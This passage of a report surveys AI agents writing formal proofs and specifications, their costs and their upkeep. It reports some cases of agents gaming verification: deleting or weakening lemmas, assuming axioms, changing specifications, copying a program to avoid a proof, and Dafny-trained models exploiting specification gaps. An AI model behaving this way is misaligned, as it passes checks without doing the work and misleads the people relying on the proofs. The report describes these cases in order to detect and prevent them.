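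Rocq's checker alone could not guarantee this result, because an agent that can edit the file may get it to pass without proving the original lemmas. The agent can delete a difficult lemma, weaken its statement, assume the conclusion as an axiom, or insert a command that tells Rocq to accept a statement without proof. The researchers blocked these tricks and checked after each attempt that every original lemma was still there, unchanged.

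Memorization is a more serious concern, because the Iris proofs have been public for years and Opus 4.7 may have seen them in training. The researchers blocked the agent's access to the internet and the project's history, and they report that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial one-line cases. That rules out simple copying, but a model could remember the idea of a proof and still write it differently. The Lean lemmas are better evidence, since nobody had proved them in Lean before, but proofs of the corresponding Rocq lemmas existed, so the agent may have been adapting arguments it had learned.

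The Lean test also shows how much the agent's success depends on dividing the argument well. The three Lean files contain 72 lemmas, while the Rocq files cover the same mathematics in 49 larger ones. The agent succeeded at the first attempt 90.3 per cent of the time in Lean and 75.5 per cent in Rocq, and Kan and colleagues attribute the higher rate in Lean to the smaller lemmas. For a new program, the agent or an expert would have to find a good division.

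With that reservation, the experiment is strong evidence that a leading model can now fill in expert-level proofs without a person's help when it is given true statements in a well-organised library. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent could have designed Iris or used it to verify a new concurrent program.

### Writing the program as well as the proof

Some benchmarks are closer to new work because the model gets only a specification and must write both the program and its proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested several models on 423 such tasks in Lean. GPT-5.4, running as an agent that could search Lean's mathematical library, solved 95.0 per cent within 50 calls to the model. Performance rose with the number of calls, so much of the success came from the chance to read errors and revise.

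The thesis also compares this plain agent with searches in which an AI system decides which branches to pursue. The better search design kept several agents' complete working histories and chose which to continue. It solved more of the moderately difficult tasks than the plain agent while processing less text. The plain agent did better on the hardest tasks, where Yao found that uninterrupted work mattered most. That fits the results on Iris, but tree search could still suit a company with many moderately difficult proofs, which may care more about price than about solving the hardest few.

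A score of 95 per cent suggests that the benchmark has become too easy, and Yao calls for harder tasks from modern code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) provides Dalek-Bench, which is drawn from curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library that Signal uses. It requires proofs that fit into a whole repository, and preliminary results were weak. Google DeepMind's later work on Signal's own encryption library suggests that proofs about a real codebase are achievable, though that project was much larger than Tan's master's thesis.

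Tan also had more success with smaller tasks. A program split Lean proofs into subgoals and returned errors to the model for repair. This raised the pass rate on a pilot set from 46.2 to 69.2 per cent without changing the model. On VERINA, a larger set of Lean tasks, a version of the method solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

Another experiment in the thesis shows how weak specifications can inflate success rates. Tan trained open models to write verified programs in Dafny, rewarding them whenever the compiler and verifier accepted the result. The score rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but the models had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications. Similarly, if a specification for max required only that the result be at least as large as both inputs, a function that returned the larger number plus a thousand would satisfy it. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models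 revise their answers, training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent, a smaller but still large improvement.

### Larger programs

The strongest evidence about new software comes from projects in F*, a programming language in which programs include specifications and an SMT solver does much of the proving. *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, a chapter in an online book about F*, describes how AI agents implemented TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic. The agents produced a first verified version in about two weeks. The program and its proofs exceed 130,000 lines, and the program compiles to about 45,000 lines of C, roughly five times as many as seL4. The client and the server can each connect to OpenSSL, a widely used TLS implementation.

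Project Everest, an earlier effort by human experts using F*, verified many components of TLS but never completed the proof of the main handshake, in which client and server agree on keys. The AI agents completed one for a single common configuration of the protocol. They built on substantial existing work, including Everest's verified cryptographic routines and a generator that produced about a third of the C code.

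The F* team also gave the agents a design to work from. It first built a much simpler calculator server and told the agents to use it as a template. It then provided a short, general definition of what it means for a program to follow a state machine (a description of the states a protocol can be in and the events that move it between them). The agents wrote the detailed state machine for TLS themselves, from the published standard and what they already knew of the protocol. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* attributes much of the success of such work to feedback loops that let agents keep checking partial solutions.

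The proof shows that the program follows the state machine, and that a client and server that exchanged the same handshake messages derive the same keys. It does not rule out an attacker reading or forging the traffic. The agents also assumed some properties of the cryptographic routines, used OpenSSL to check certificates, and needed a few hundred lines of unverified C to run the test programs. The F* team does not consider the result ready for production. To compete commercially, it would still have to match existing implementations on speed and support the many options it leaves out.

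A second project produced a garbage collector, the part of a language's supporting code that finds and reuses memory a program no longer needs. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of program and proof for it. The resulting C code can replace the collector in OCaml 4.14.0, and the team has tested it with that version's compiler and runtime. Because the original collector defines what a replacement must do, this project is closer to industrial work than a benchmark exercise is. But the team's account doesn't compare the two collectors' speed, which would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to switch.

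Agents have also formalised much of a standard algorithms textbook in F*, although Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes the result as incomplete and far from polished. Agents on other projects have consulted the formalisation to learn how to write certain kinds of proof. If that continues, a shortage of example proofs may become less of a problem.

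*Proofs Promptly*, by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, describes projects in which AI agents wrote verified data structures, translated unverified code into a formal language and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. Human experts described each problem in ordinary language, reviewed specifications that the agents had drafted, and occasionally supplied a key invariant. Three experts finished in two weeks what they estimate would have taken about half a year by hand. They call their account anecdotal, and they had no second team doing the same work without AI. Even if a project needs an expert for only one invariant, it must have an expert available.

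### Mathematics and the two kinds of scale

Formal mathematics has produced much longer texts than any of these programs. A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from November 2026 has 17 million lines of Lean, and a formalisation of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, has 16 million. seL4's 200,000 lines would be about 1 per cent of either. Lean's main mathematical library, which a large community had built over years, contained just over two million lines in 2025. Proof length alone is therefore no longer much of an obstacle.

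Success in mathematics has been a poor guide to success with software. Zhang and colleagues note that the best system solved 99.6 per cent of miniF2F, a popular set of mathematical problems, when the best published result on seL4 theorems was 27 per cent. Models have far fewer examples to learn from in software, because each project invents its own definitions and often its own tactics, whereas mathematicians share definitions and have explained many of their proofs in textbooks. A famous conjecture also has a short statement that experts agree on, but the formal description of TLS takes a few thousand lines and covers only one configuration. Programs also keep changing, unlike proved theorems.

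Donaldson distinguishes two kinds of scale. He expects AI to ease proof scale, which is the amount of proof that a large system needs. But AI may not ease algorithmic scale, which is the amount of computing that an automatic tool needs to examine every state a program can reach.

Two threads that take 10 steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 orders. With 20 steps each, the number rises to about 138 billion. A tool that explored every order would soon run out of time, no matter how good a language model was at writing proofs.

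A proof can often avoid the search. If an invariant holds at the start and no step by either thread can break it, it holds for every order of steps, so nobody needs to list the orders. The Iris library supports this reasoning, so the agent's success there suggests that AI can turn some problems of algorithmic scale into problems of proof scale, though someone still has to find the invariant. In F*, Dafny and similar tools, the SMT solver can run out of time on a large formula. An agent can then split the argument into smaller pieces until the solver can finish each one, but that makes the proof longer, and someone has to maintain the extra pieces when the program changes.

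## What AI-written proofs cost to produce and maintain

The worked example assumed, for illustration, that AI makes proof 20 times cheaper. Several people have published how many tokens, hours or dollars they spent on their own AI-written proofs. Most counted only part of the total, and nearly all had to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI.

### Hickey's accounts

Hickey kept the most careful records. AI companies charge by the token, so he metered the tokens his agents produced during the last 4.86 days of his 37-day project. In that time the agents produced 28.07 million tokens and added 56,951 lines of Lean. Hickey worked for 37 hours and 21 minutes, or nearly eight hours a day, so directing the agents was a full-time job. The hours are approximate, because he counted any gap of up to 20 minutes between his messages as work. His first estimate was more than 44 hours,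 but it included some messages that one agent had typed to the others and that were logged as his.

Hickey gives no price, because he paid for subscriptions and not for each request. A rough price is possible using the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.1, one of its leading models, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. If a person-year costs $200,000 and has 2,000 working hours, Hickey's time cost $100 an hour:

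```
28.07 million tokens × $50 per million   ≈ $1,400
37.35 hours × $100 per hour              ≈ $3,700
total                                    ≈ $5,100, or 9 cents per line
```

On these assumptions, Hickey's time cost more than twice as much as the tokens his agents produced. At the same salary, seL4's proofs cost about $13 per line ($2.2 million for 165,000 lines). These figures don't show that AI has made proof 150 times cheaper, because Hickey's project was mostly mathematics and AI systems tend to write longer proofs than people do. *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes one experiment in which the AI-written proofs were twice as long as the human ones.

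Hickey warns against applying his figures even to the rest of his own project, because they cover only work done after the agents had proved all the main theorems. The figures also come from a single expert with decades of experience. His agents needed more direction on software than on mathematics. In the mathematics repository, 43.0 per cent of the agents' updates came during stretches of at least an hour without a message from him, compared with 24.4 per cent in the repository for the compiler and processor.

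Hickey withdrew his figure for how much verification added to the cost. It had suggested that the traditional overhead of 10 to 100 times no longer applied, but results varied 52-fold between runs, and one of the three runs fell within that range. He then told his agents never to quote such a ratio again. If repeated runs can differ this much, one run of any project is weak evidence of what the next will cost.

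### The Move borrow checker

The most useful comparison with human work comes from Move, a programming language for smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital assets on a blockchain). Move's borrow checker rejects any program that might follow a reference to data that has since moved or disappeared. Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues (2026) designed new rules for the borrow checker and proved in Lean that a program that satisfies them cannot do this. Ilya Sergey, one of the team, did the Lean work with Claude Code in 27 working days, producing about 39,000 lines, including tests.

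A presentation by Lean's developers puts the same work at 5 to 6 months without AI. With 250 working days in a year, that is 104 to 125 days:

```
104 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.9
125 ÷ 27 ≈ 4.6
```

The saving is therefore roughly four- to fivefold. But Nowacki and colleagues write that such a project would traditionally take a person-year, which would make the saving about ninefold. Both baselines are estimates, because nobody did the work without AI, and they differ by a factor of two.

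The 27 days also leave out some preparation. Sergey (2026), in *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker*, lists exploratory work from May 2024 to November 2025 and work on the rules in December 2025, before the main effort began. The estimate of 5 to 6 months may leave out the same preparation. If that preparation took 20 days with or without AI, the saving on the whole project would be about threefold.

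Sergey estimates that steering the AI system took about 30 per cent of the effort. He read proof outlines, broke large theorems into small lemmas and stopped attempts that weren't making progress, but he rarely wrote any proof himself. The model suggested most of the 35 parts of the main invariant, which is encouraging because invariants took so much of the work on seL4. It did worse when a proof needed a new idea. For example, it tried to prove that all references in use at the same time are connected to one another, which is false, so Sergey had to find a different argument.

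If the work needed for seL4's proofs had fallen by a factor of only four to five, the 11 person-years of proof in the worked example would have dropped to between 2.2 and 2.75, instead of 0.55. The verified program would then take 3.4 to 4.0 person-years in total, about twice as many as the example assumed. The unverified program would still take 0.22 person-years plus review.

Other teams have reported larger savings, but their figures also depend on what they counted:

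| Work | With AI | Estimate without AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move borrow checker, Lean's estimate | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months | 4- to 5-fold |
| Move borrow checker, Nowacki and colleagues' estimate | 27 working days | 1 person-year | 9-fold |
| Data structures and other programs, Ioannidis and colleagues | 2 weeks | half a year | 13-fold |
| Translation of a textbook's theorems, Theorem Labs | 2 person-days | 2.75 person-years | 340-fold |

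The last row comes from Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a project in which AI models translated 1,276 formal statements from a textbook and proved the translations correct. The models completed 97 per cent of the statements on their own. People solved six very hard ones in about two days, after which the models finished the rest. The two days don't include computing or the time spent building the software that set up the tasks. That software could also generate every specification automatically, because a translation has to mean the same as the original, but most new programs have no original to match.

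### What proofs cost in dollars

The largest project with a published token count is Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The Next Web multiplied this by the list price of a comparable model:

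```
6 billion tokens × $50 per million  = $300,000
$300,000 ÷ 13 million lines         ≈ 2.3 cents per line
```

Nobody paid the $300,000, since Anthropic used an internal model and its own computers. The figure is also not directly comparable to the £1 million, five-year grant that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard received to formalise the same theorem, because the grant covers work that the $300,000 does not. Buzzard is following a more modern version of the proof, and his grant also requires him to contribute number theory to Lean's main library and to write a guide to the proof for human readers.

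At 2.3 cents per line, a proof as long as seL4's (165,000 lines) would cost less than $4,000. Verifying a new operating-system kernel would cost much more. Anthropic's agents followed a published proof that mathematicians had already checked, while a team verifying new software has to work out whether the program is correct and why.

Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes a less successful project, an attempt to prove that two ways of describing borrowed data in Rust always stay in agreement. Claude quickly proved most of the cases. One remaining case took four days, more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, and about $3,000 in fees, and five lemmas were still unproved at the end. The last two of Claude's four attempts produced about 2,200 lines between them. If the entire bill is assigned to those lines, each cost about $1.36, about 60 times as much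 as a line of the Fermat proof.

A student then finished the proof in two days. At $200,000 per person-year, the student's time was worth about $1,600, roughly half the $3,000 spent on Claude's failed attempts. But the student used some of Claude's definitions and lemmas, and notes on which approaches had failed, so part of that $3,000 helped produce the final proof.

By Fiducia's rough count, Claude solved 80 per cent of the project's proof tasks with 5 per cent of the budget, while the other 20 per cent used the remaining 95 per cent. A hard task therefore cost, on average, about 76 times as much as an easy one. If that pattern is common, the average price of an AI-written proof depends mostly on how many hard lemmas it contains and how soon someone stops the model when it gets stuck. Fiducia recommends handing the proof to a person if the model has made no progress after a day and $500.

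Users can also run out of tokens before they run out of money. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes an experiment at the software company Tweag. Spiwack, who has a doctorate in formal proof, wrote specifications for a small SAT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true) and had an AI agent write nearly all the code and all the proofs in Rocq. His weekly token allowance usually ran out in less than two days. He guesses that the proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the code. A cheaper model gave disastrous results.

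Spiwack found this method much faster than writing both program and proof by hand, but he thinks writing the program by hand without a proof would have been faster still. A competitor who skips verification only has to write the program, and can use AI for that too. Much of the extra time went on an invariant about 50 lines long. He left parts of it out, waited while the agent failed to prove it, corrected it and tried again. This was one small experiment, as he admits, but few other accounts compare the time taken with a proof to the time taken without one.

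### What the figures leave out

The Fermat figure appears to cover only the successful run. In earlier runs, the agents had lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved the problem with Prove2Me, a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which and let agents search for results they could reuse. A company starting a similar project would have to budget for both the failed runs and the platform, although the failed runs did produce about 7 per cent of the final proof, not counting routine text.

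The Fermat figure and the price calculated for Hickey's project both leave out input tokens, the text that a model reads before it replies. An agent may have to reread its instructions, the relevant files and its earlier work with every request. Hickey's agents made 36,844 requests in the metered period. If each request sent the model 50,000 tokens, the total would be about 1.8 billion. At $1 per million, a fiftieth of the output price, that input would cost about $1,800, more than the $1,400 for output. The 50,000 and the $1 are invented to illustrate how input can easily double the bill.

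Checking takes time as well. The Fermat proof is a little over five times as long as Lean's main library, but Buzzard found that it took nearly 20 times as long to compile on a machine with 96 processor cores. Kaliszyk's team also found checking slow when an AI agent formalised part of a topology textbook in Isabelle, because a single badly chosen automatic step could waste minutes. The agent therefore outlined each proof first, leaving a marked gap for every difficult step. It then ran Sledgehammer on all the gaps together, kept the fastest proofs, and split the remaining steps into smaller ones. It wrote 78,277 lines in 19 active days.

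Developers can reduce the delay by paying to run more agents at once. In another of Kaliszyk's experiments, four agents competed for rewards for proving theorems. Together they wrote about 39,000 lines a day, compared with 7,000 for one agent working alone, until the team exhausted its budget for language models. A company worried about reaching the market late may be willing to pay for that speed, which the small pool of human experts could not have matched at any price.

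The published projects are also easier than average. Sergey says his went so well because it used a standard proof method with many examples for the model to learn from, an expert had approved the overall strategy, and Move's compiler came with plenty of test programs. He expected worse results from less conventional proofs, such as those in Iris. Kan and colleagues' agent did prove thousands of Iris lemmas, but people had already worked out what the lemmas should state. Researchers are also more likely to write about a success than a failure, so Fiducia's account may be less unusual than it looks.

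### Why upkeep used to cost so much

A company pays for the first proof once, but it may change its software every week. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that such changes would make formal verification impractical. Donaldson quotes them as saying that the discontinuous nature of programming "sounds the death knell for verification". By "discontinuous" they meant that a small change to a program can have large effects. They accepted that a sufficiently determined researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if the program then stayed the same. But real programs change, and they saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original.

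After adding reply capabilities, a feature that lets a program answer the sender of a message, the seL4 team needed about a person-year to verify its kernel again. The original proofs had taken 11 person-years, so a modified program can be much easier to verify than a new one. But updating the proofs for this one feature still took nearly half as much effort as designing and building the entire kernel, which had taken 2.2 person-years.

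One change can affect many proofs because every operation must preserve every invariant. In a system with 10 invariants and 10 operations, a new operation needs 10 new checks, one for each invariant. If the operation also needs a new invariant, that invariant must be checked against all 11 operations, for a total of 21 new checks. Similarly, if a lemma turns out to need an extra assumption, someone has to show that the assumption holds wherever the lemma, or any result that depends on it, is used.

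### Brittle solvers

With an auto-active verifier, a proof can fail even though nothing important has changed. Suppose an SMT solver is given the fact that every number in a list is at most m, and it has to show that 7, which is in the list, is at most m. It must apply the general fact to 7. This is obvious to a person, but a solver may have thousands of general facts and an unlimited choice of values to try in each. It chooses by rules of thumb, often by searching for expressions of a certain shape. Each choice produces new expressions, which lead to further choices.

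Renaming a variable or reordering two assumptions can send the solver's search in a different direction. A proof that used to take a second may then time out, even though the meaning of the program and its specification hasn't changed. The programmer can rarely tell why from the error message, and so has to try extra annotations until the solver succeeds.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses Dafny heavily and has had this problem in production. Donaldson cites reports from AWS that verified code stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits, and that this discouraged teams from adopting Dafny. Engineers working on the verified software that controls access to AWS resources found that the problem worsened as the code grew, until it delayed deployments. In a competitive market, such delays may matter more than the engineers' wages, because a company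 cannot plan around a proof that might fail after any edit.

Similar experiences helped motivate Lean. De Moura had earlier created Z3, a widely used SMT solver that helped Microsoft find thousands of bugs. But according to Lean's developers, Z3's proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proving with proofs that people write step by step.

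### How well AI repairs proofs

Repairing brittle proofs suits an AI agent because the code is already correct and the verifier shows exactly what it can no longer prove. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes an example from AdaCore, the company that develops SPARK. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved that some code for copying data in memory was correct. The code had not changed, but a newer version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. Ochem knew how to fix it but expected the work to take several days and kept putting it off. With a few hints, an AI agent fixed it in about an hour.

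Ochem then asked the agent to make the proof easier for the prover. The agent cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120. The session consisted mostly of running the prover, which Ochem considers much cheaper than running a large language model.

The case shows that AI can undo some of the damage from brittle solvers, but the conditions were favourable. The old code already contained annotations explaining why it was correct, so the agent did not have to invent the argument, and nobody had changed what the program did. Ochem is also AdaCore's chief product officer, and cheaper maintenance would help the company sell SPARK.

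Spiwack reports that when he changed the program itself, the agent usually updated the affected proofs and added missing lemmas in other files without being told where they belonged. If it concluded that something was impossible to prove, it gave him a counterexample that helped him find the mistake. He thought coding agents clearly made it easier to modify programs that already had proofs, though he doubted they were an efficient way to write new verified programs.

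The agent also took shortcuts. It changed specifications, assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and once copied the whole program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was correct. Spiwack therefore recommends keeping the important theorem statements in a separate place, where a person will notice any change. Each repair still requires some human work, even if the agent writes all of the new proof.

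The Move project is the best evidence on how the effort of updating a proof depends on the kind of change. Nowacki and colleagues report that the AI system was better at proof repair than at anything else. After the main proof was complete, Sergey added vectors (lists of values) and enums (data types that can take one of several forms) to the language. Adding vectors affected more than 30 files, but nearly all needed the same kind of edit, and the work took one day and about 3,000 lines. Adding enums broke an argument that the old proof relied on, because an enum's fields can disappear when it changes form.

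The model proposed a way to represent enums that did not work, so Sergey had to design another. Adding enums took five days and about 5,000 lines. The team wrote only 1,000 lines a day for enums, compared with 3,000 for vectors, so a longer proof does not explain the difference in time. AI seems to speed up changes when the old reasoning still works, but changes that need new reasoning still take an expert several days.

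Failed proofs can also make some of this effort worthwhile by exposing mistakes. While proving the rules correct, the team found three mistakes that tests and code review had missed. Two were errors in writing the rules down in Lean, and the third was a design error that made the checker reject valid programs.

The presentation by Lean's developers includes a more confident claim about SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, which engineers are rewriting in Rust and verifying in Lean. They keep adding versions optimised for particular processors, and the proofs have to cover those too. The presentation quotes Son Ho, who works on the project at Microsoft: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." If that remains true, proof will no longer delay development on the project, but the quote includes no figures for cost or staff.

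Donaldson expects agents to watch for proofs that break after an update and to adjust the solver's settings and the annotations until the proofs work again. He thinks the argument from 1979 will be much weaker if AI can keep proofs up to date largely automatically. The evidence from 2026 supports him on routine repairs, but it is too early to know what happens after several years of them. Spiwack ended up with a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that he did not understand, and when the agent was slow he could not tell whether it was on the wrong track or the proof was badly organised. A human expert who had struggled with such a proof would probably have reorganised it. If an agent keeps adding to it instead, each later repair may take more work.

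### First cost and lifetime cost

The total cost of a proof over the life of a program is:

```
lifetime cost = first proof + number of changes × average cost of a change
```

Upkeep becomes the larger part once the number of changes exceeds the cost of the first proof divided by the cost of a change. The two projects with figures for both give a rough idea of when that happens. For Move, the original version took 21 of the 27 days, and the two added features took the other six:

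| Project and type of change | First version | One change | Changes before upkeep is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 without AI, a feature like reply capabilities | 11 person-years | 1 person-year | 11 |
| Move with AI, a feature like vectors | 21 days | 1 day | 21 |
| Move with AI, a feature like enums | 21 days | 5 days | 4 |

These are all large changes, and many bug fixes would cost less. But a commercial program that gains a few substantial features a year would reach any of these totals within a few years. For software under active development, lifetime cost therefore still dominates, as it did before AI. AI has made both the first proof and its upkeep much cheaper. Upkeep has probably become a smaller share of the total for routine changes, but the Move figures show no sign of this for changes that need new reasoning.

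For a component that rarely changes, such as a standard encryption routine or a program that reads a fixed file format, the first proof accounts for most of the cost. A company can also reduce maintenance costs by verifying a small, stable core and leaving the parts that change every week unverified, much as Klein proposed for systems built on seL4.

AI also lets competitors change their software more often. Suppose AI raises the number of features added to an unverified product from 10 a year to 50. A developer with a verified product who wants to keep up must then update the proof 50 times a year instead of 10. The yearly cost of maintaining the proof will rise unless the cost of each update falls by at least 80%.

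## Whether AI also cheapens specification

Even if AI made proofs and repairs almost free, somebody would still have to supply the specification, and on the bottleneck view that cost limits the total saving. AI systems now write specifications too, but how much this helps depends on what a specification is for. A tool can check whether a specification written only to help it find a proof does so, but no tool can check whether a top-level specification correctly states what the customer wants.

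### Specifications that serve a proof

The earlier function that finds the largest number in a list has the loop invariant that the stored number is the largest seen so far. Its top-level specification requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it.

Suppose an AI system supplies the invariant. If the invariant states that the stored number is always the first in the list, the verifier rejects it as false. If it states only that the stored number occurs somewhere in the list, the verifier accepts it but can't prove the top-level specification from it. The developer learns that something is wrong in both cases without reading the invariant.

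Contracts on internal functions work much the same way. A contract is a function's preconditions and postconditions, and the verifier relies on it wherever another function calls that function. The proof fails at the call if the precondition is too strict, and the proof of the calling function fails if the postcondition is too weak.

The top-level specification has no such safeguard. If an AI system specified only that the result must occur in the list, a function that always returned the first number would satisfy the specification, and every proof would succeed. The outermost precondition also lacks a safeguard, because no verified caller has to meet it. This is why the verified zlib library could end up with a guarantee that holds only up to one gigabyte.

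The seL4 engineers counted invariants as part of the proof. AI that writes invariants and internal contracts therefore makes proof cheaper, but the cost of specification still limits savings to the same maximum.

### SpecAgent

*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes loop invariants and function contracts for existing C programs. One AI agent plans which functions and loops need them, and another writes them. The verifier Frama-C then tries to prove that the code satisfies them. A third agent diagnoses failures, and a fourth looks for contracts that are true but too weak. The agents may change the annotations but not the code.

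Unlike earlier tools, SpecAgent can revise a contract it has already proved. This matters when one function calls another whose postcondition is too weak. The caller's proof fails, and earlier tools kept rewriting the caller's contract even though the fault was in the called function's postcondition.

SpecAgent also has a simple test for weak contracts. Suppose a contract for max requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. SpecAgent writes a short program that calls max twice with the same inputs, say 3 and 5, and uses Frama-C to try to prove from the contract alone that the two results are equal. The proof fails because the contract allows the first call to return 5 and the second to return 1,005. If the contract also requires the result to be one of the inputs, only 5 is possible and the proof succeeds.

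The researchers tested the system on 50 programs that already had reference specifications and averaged 456 lines. When SpecAgent used the model DeepSeek-V4, 96.82 per cent of its annotations were correct, meaning that Frama-C could prove them about the code. The annotations were at least as strong as 88.95 per cent of the reference specifications. OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol with access to Frama-C, scored 96.14 and 82.39 per cent on the same two measures, so the models, rather than SpecAgent's design, account for much of the ability.

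A more practical test was whether the annotations were strong enough to prove 811 properties that other people had already chosen. SpecAgent proved 604 of them and the best rival, Codex, 523. Results varied widely between programs:

| Program | Properties | Proved with SpecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| X.509 parser | 140 | 140 |
| Contiki, an operating system for small devices | 163 | 137 |
| Atomthreads, a scheduler for small devices | 239 | 109 |
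| Short test programs, averaging 28 lines | 269 | 218 |

On Atomthreads, people would have to finish more than half of the work. For all three real programs, the properties concerned runtime errors, such as reading outside an array. Every C program should avoid these errors, so nobody had to decide what these particular programs were meant to do.

### Sixty-two cents and five months

Ma and colleagues report that SpecAgent costs an average of $0.62 in model fees and takes 28 minutes per program. They contrast the running time with the five calendar months that people needed to specify and verify the X.509 parser. These figures measure different work, so they don't show that specification is now almost free.

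X.509 is the standard format for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In *Journey to a RTE-free X.509 parser*, Ebalard, Mouy and Benadjila (2019) describe how they wrote a C program to read these certificates, with the limits of verification tools in mind, and proved with Frama-C that it has no runtime errors. SpecAgent therefore started from finished code that suited Frama-C and that people had already proved free of runtime errors. The 140 properties were also already in place. On new code, a failed proof may mean that the program has a bug, so somebody has to check whether it does.

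The five months and the $0.62 are also in different units. Five calendar months could represent very different numbers of working hours, and $0.62 is an average over many programs, not the cost for the parser. That average excludes the work of building SpecAgent and any human effort on properties it fails to prove. The verified parser has also been public since 2019, so its annotations may have been in the models' training data.

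Even if the parser has no runtime errors, it might still read certificates incorrectly, for example by getting an expiry date wrong. Benadjila, Ebalard and Mouy (2019) treat such logical bugs as a separate problem in a later talk, *(Adventures of the) Verification of a X.509 parser (with Frama-C)*. For a fair comparison, an engineer and SpecAgent would have to start from the same unannotated code, and researchers would have to count the hours needed to finish whatever SpecAgent left unproved.

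### Specula

SpecAgent leaves the choice of property to people, but Specula (Cheng, Su and colleagues, July 2026) works out what a system should guarantee. It writes specifications in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. Each specification has a model of how the code behaves and a list of invariants that every state must satisfy. A model checker then searches the model for a state that breaks an invariant. The search usually stops at some depth, so it can find bugs but is not a proof about the code.

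Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, including the database MongoDB, and 207 of them were new. The researchers have reported 89, and developers have confirmed 68 so far. A typical run took 3.7 hours and cost $57 in model fees (range $19 to $168). Some of the same researchers had earlier spent months writing TLA+ specifications by hand for two systems. Some human work remains; in one case, people spent an hour and a half confirming two bugs after a six-hour run.

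The low price depends on having one of the best models. Specula found 62 bugs across five systems with Claude Opus 4.8. It found 10 with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 61 per cent as much to run, and none with the still smaller Haiku 4.5.

To judge the models, the researchers recorded real runs of the code and checked that the model allowed every step. An agent can pass this check by making the model too permissive, for example by letting a server vote for any candidate in an election. So Specula also checks that the model satisfies the invariants, which an overly permissive model is likely to break. When the search finds a possible bug, an agent has to reproduce it in the running code. In the 14 systems checked with the latest version, Specula reproduced all 136 bugs it reported.

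On SysMoBench, a benchmark for TLA+ models, Specula scored 100 per cent on the five systems, compared with 81 per cent for Claude Code without special tools. But SysMoBench cannot grade invariants, because it needs correct ones as input, which the researchers wrote by hand. The evidence that Specula writes good models is therefore stronger than the evidence that its invariants cover everything they should.

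Specula's method is better at correcting invariants that are too strict than ones that are missing or too loose. An overly strict invariant produces counterexamples, which the agents can investigate. For the network operating system SONiC, the agent first wrote that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. The search kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as when one gateway is handing over to the other, and the agent arrived at a correct rule after four revisions. A missing or overly loose invariant produces no counterexamples, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their invariants may not capture every property a system should have.

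### When a specification copies the code

Specula cites the code or its comments as evidence for about 87 per cent of its invariants, and documentation or published literature for only 20 per cent (an invariant can have several sources). The code was useful for MongoDB, which keeps copies of its data on several servers. Under the usual rule, an entry counts as committed only once most servers have saved it to permanent storage, but users can save time by setting MongoDB to count it once most servers hold it in memory. Specula found this change in the revision history and adopted the weaker rule. This was correct because the developers had made the change on purpose, but the code might have looked the same if a programmer had weakened the rule by accident.

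An international aviation rule requires jets to carry a final fuel reserve of 30 minutes and piston-engined aircraft to carry 45 minutes. In a smaller example of what can go wrong, Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, swapped the two numbers in a short program and asked AI systems to review it without giving them the rule. Claude missed the mistake in all five attempts and confidently described the swapped numbers as the official ones. Codex also missed it every time, while Gemini caught it every time.

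Now suppose that an AI system had to write a specification from the faulty program. It could easily write this:

```
if the aircraft is a jet:              reserve = 45 minutes
if the aircraft has piston engines:    reserve = 30 minutes
```

The program satisfies this specification, so the proof succeeds. The specification allows exactly one answer for each kind of aircraft, so it is not weak and would pass SpecAgent's test. Only a comparison with the aviation rule exposes the mistake. Zietsman's experiments show that a model may lack the outside knowledge needed to notice such a mistake. All four systems tested also missed a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes in every attempt. The experiments were small, used planted bugs and concerned code review, so they do not show how often AI-written specifications repeat mistakes.

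A weak specification is a problem because it is easy to prove that a program meets it. If the fuel program's specification required only a positive reserve, both the correct and the swapped versions would satisfy it. Training that rewards finished proofs can therefore favour bad specifications, as Tan found when models learned to exploit gaps in their specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) introduces a benchmark suited to finding both faults, with 1,403 correct and incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems and the original problem descriptions. An AI-written specification fails to capture the task if an incorrect solution satisfies it.

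### Specifications written from a description

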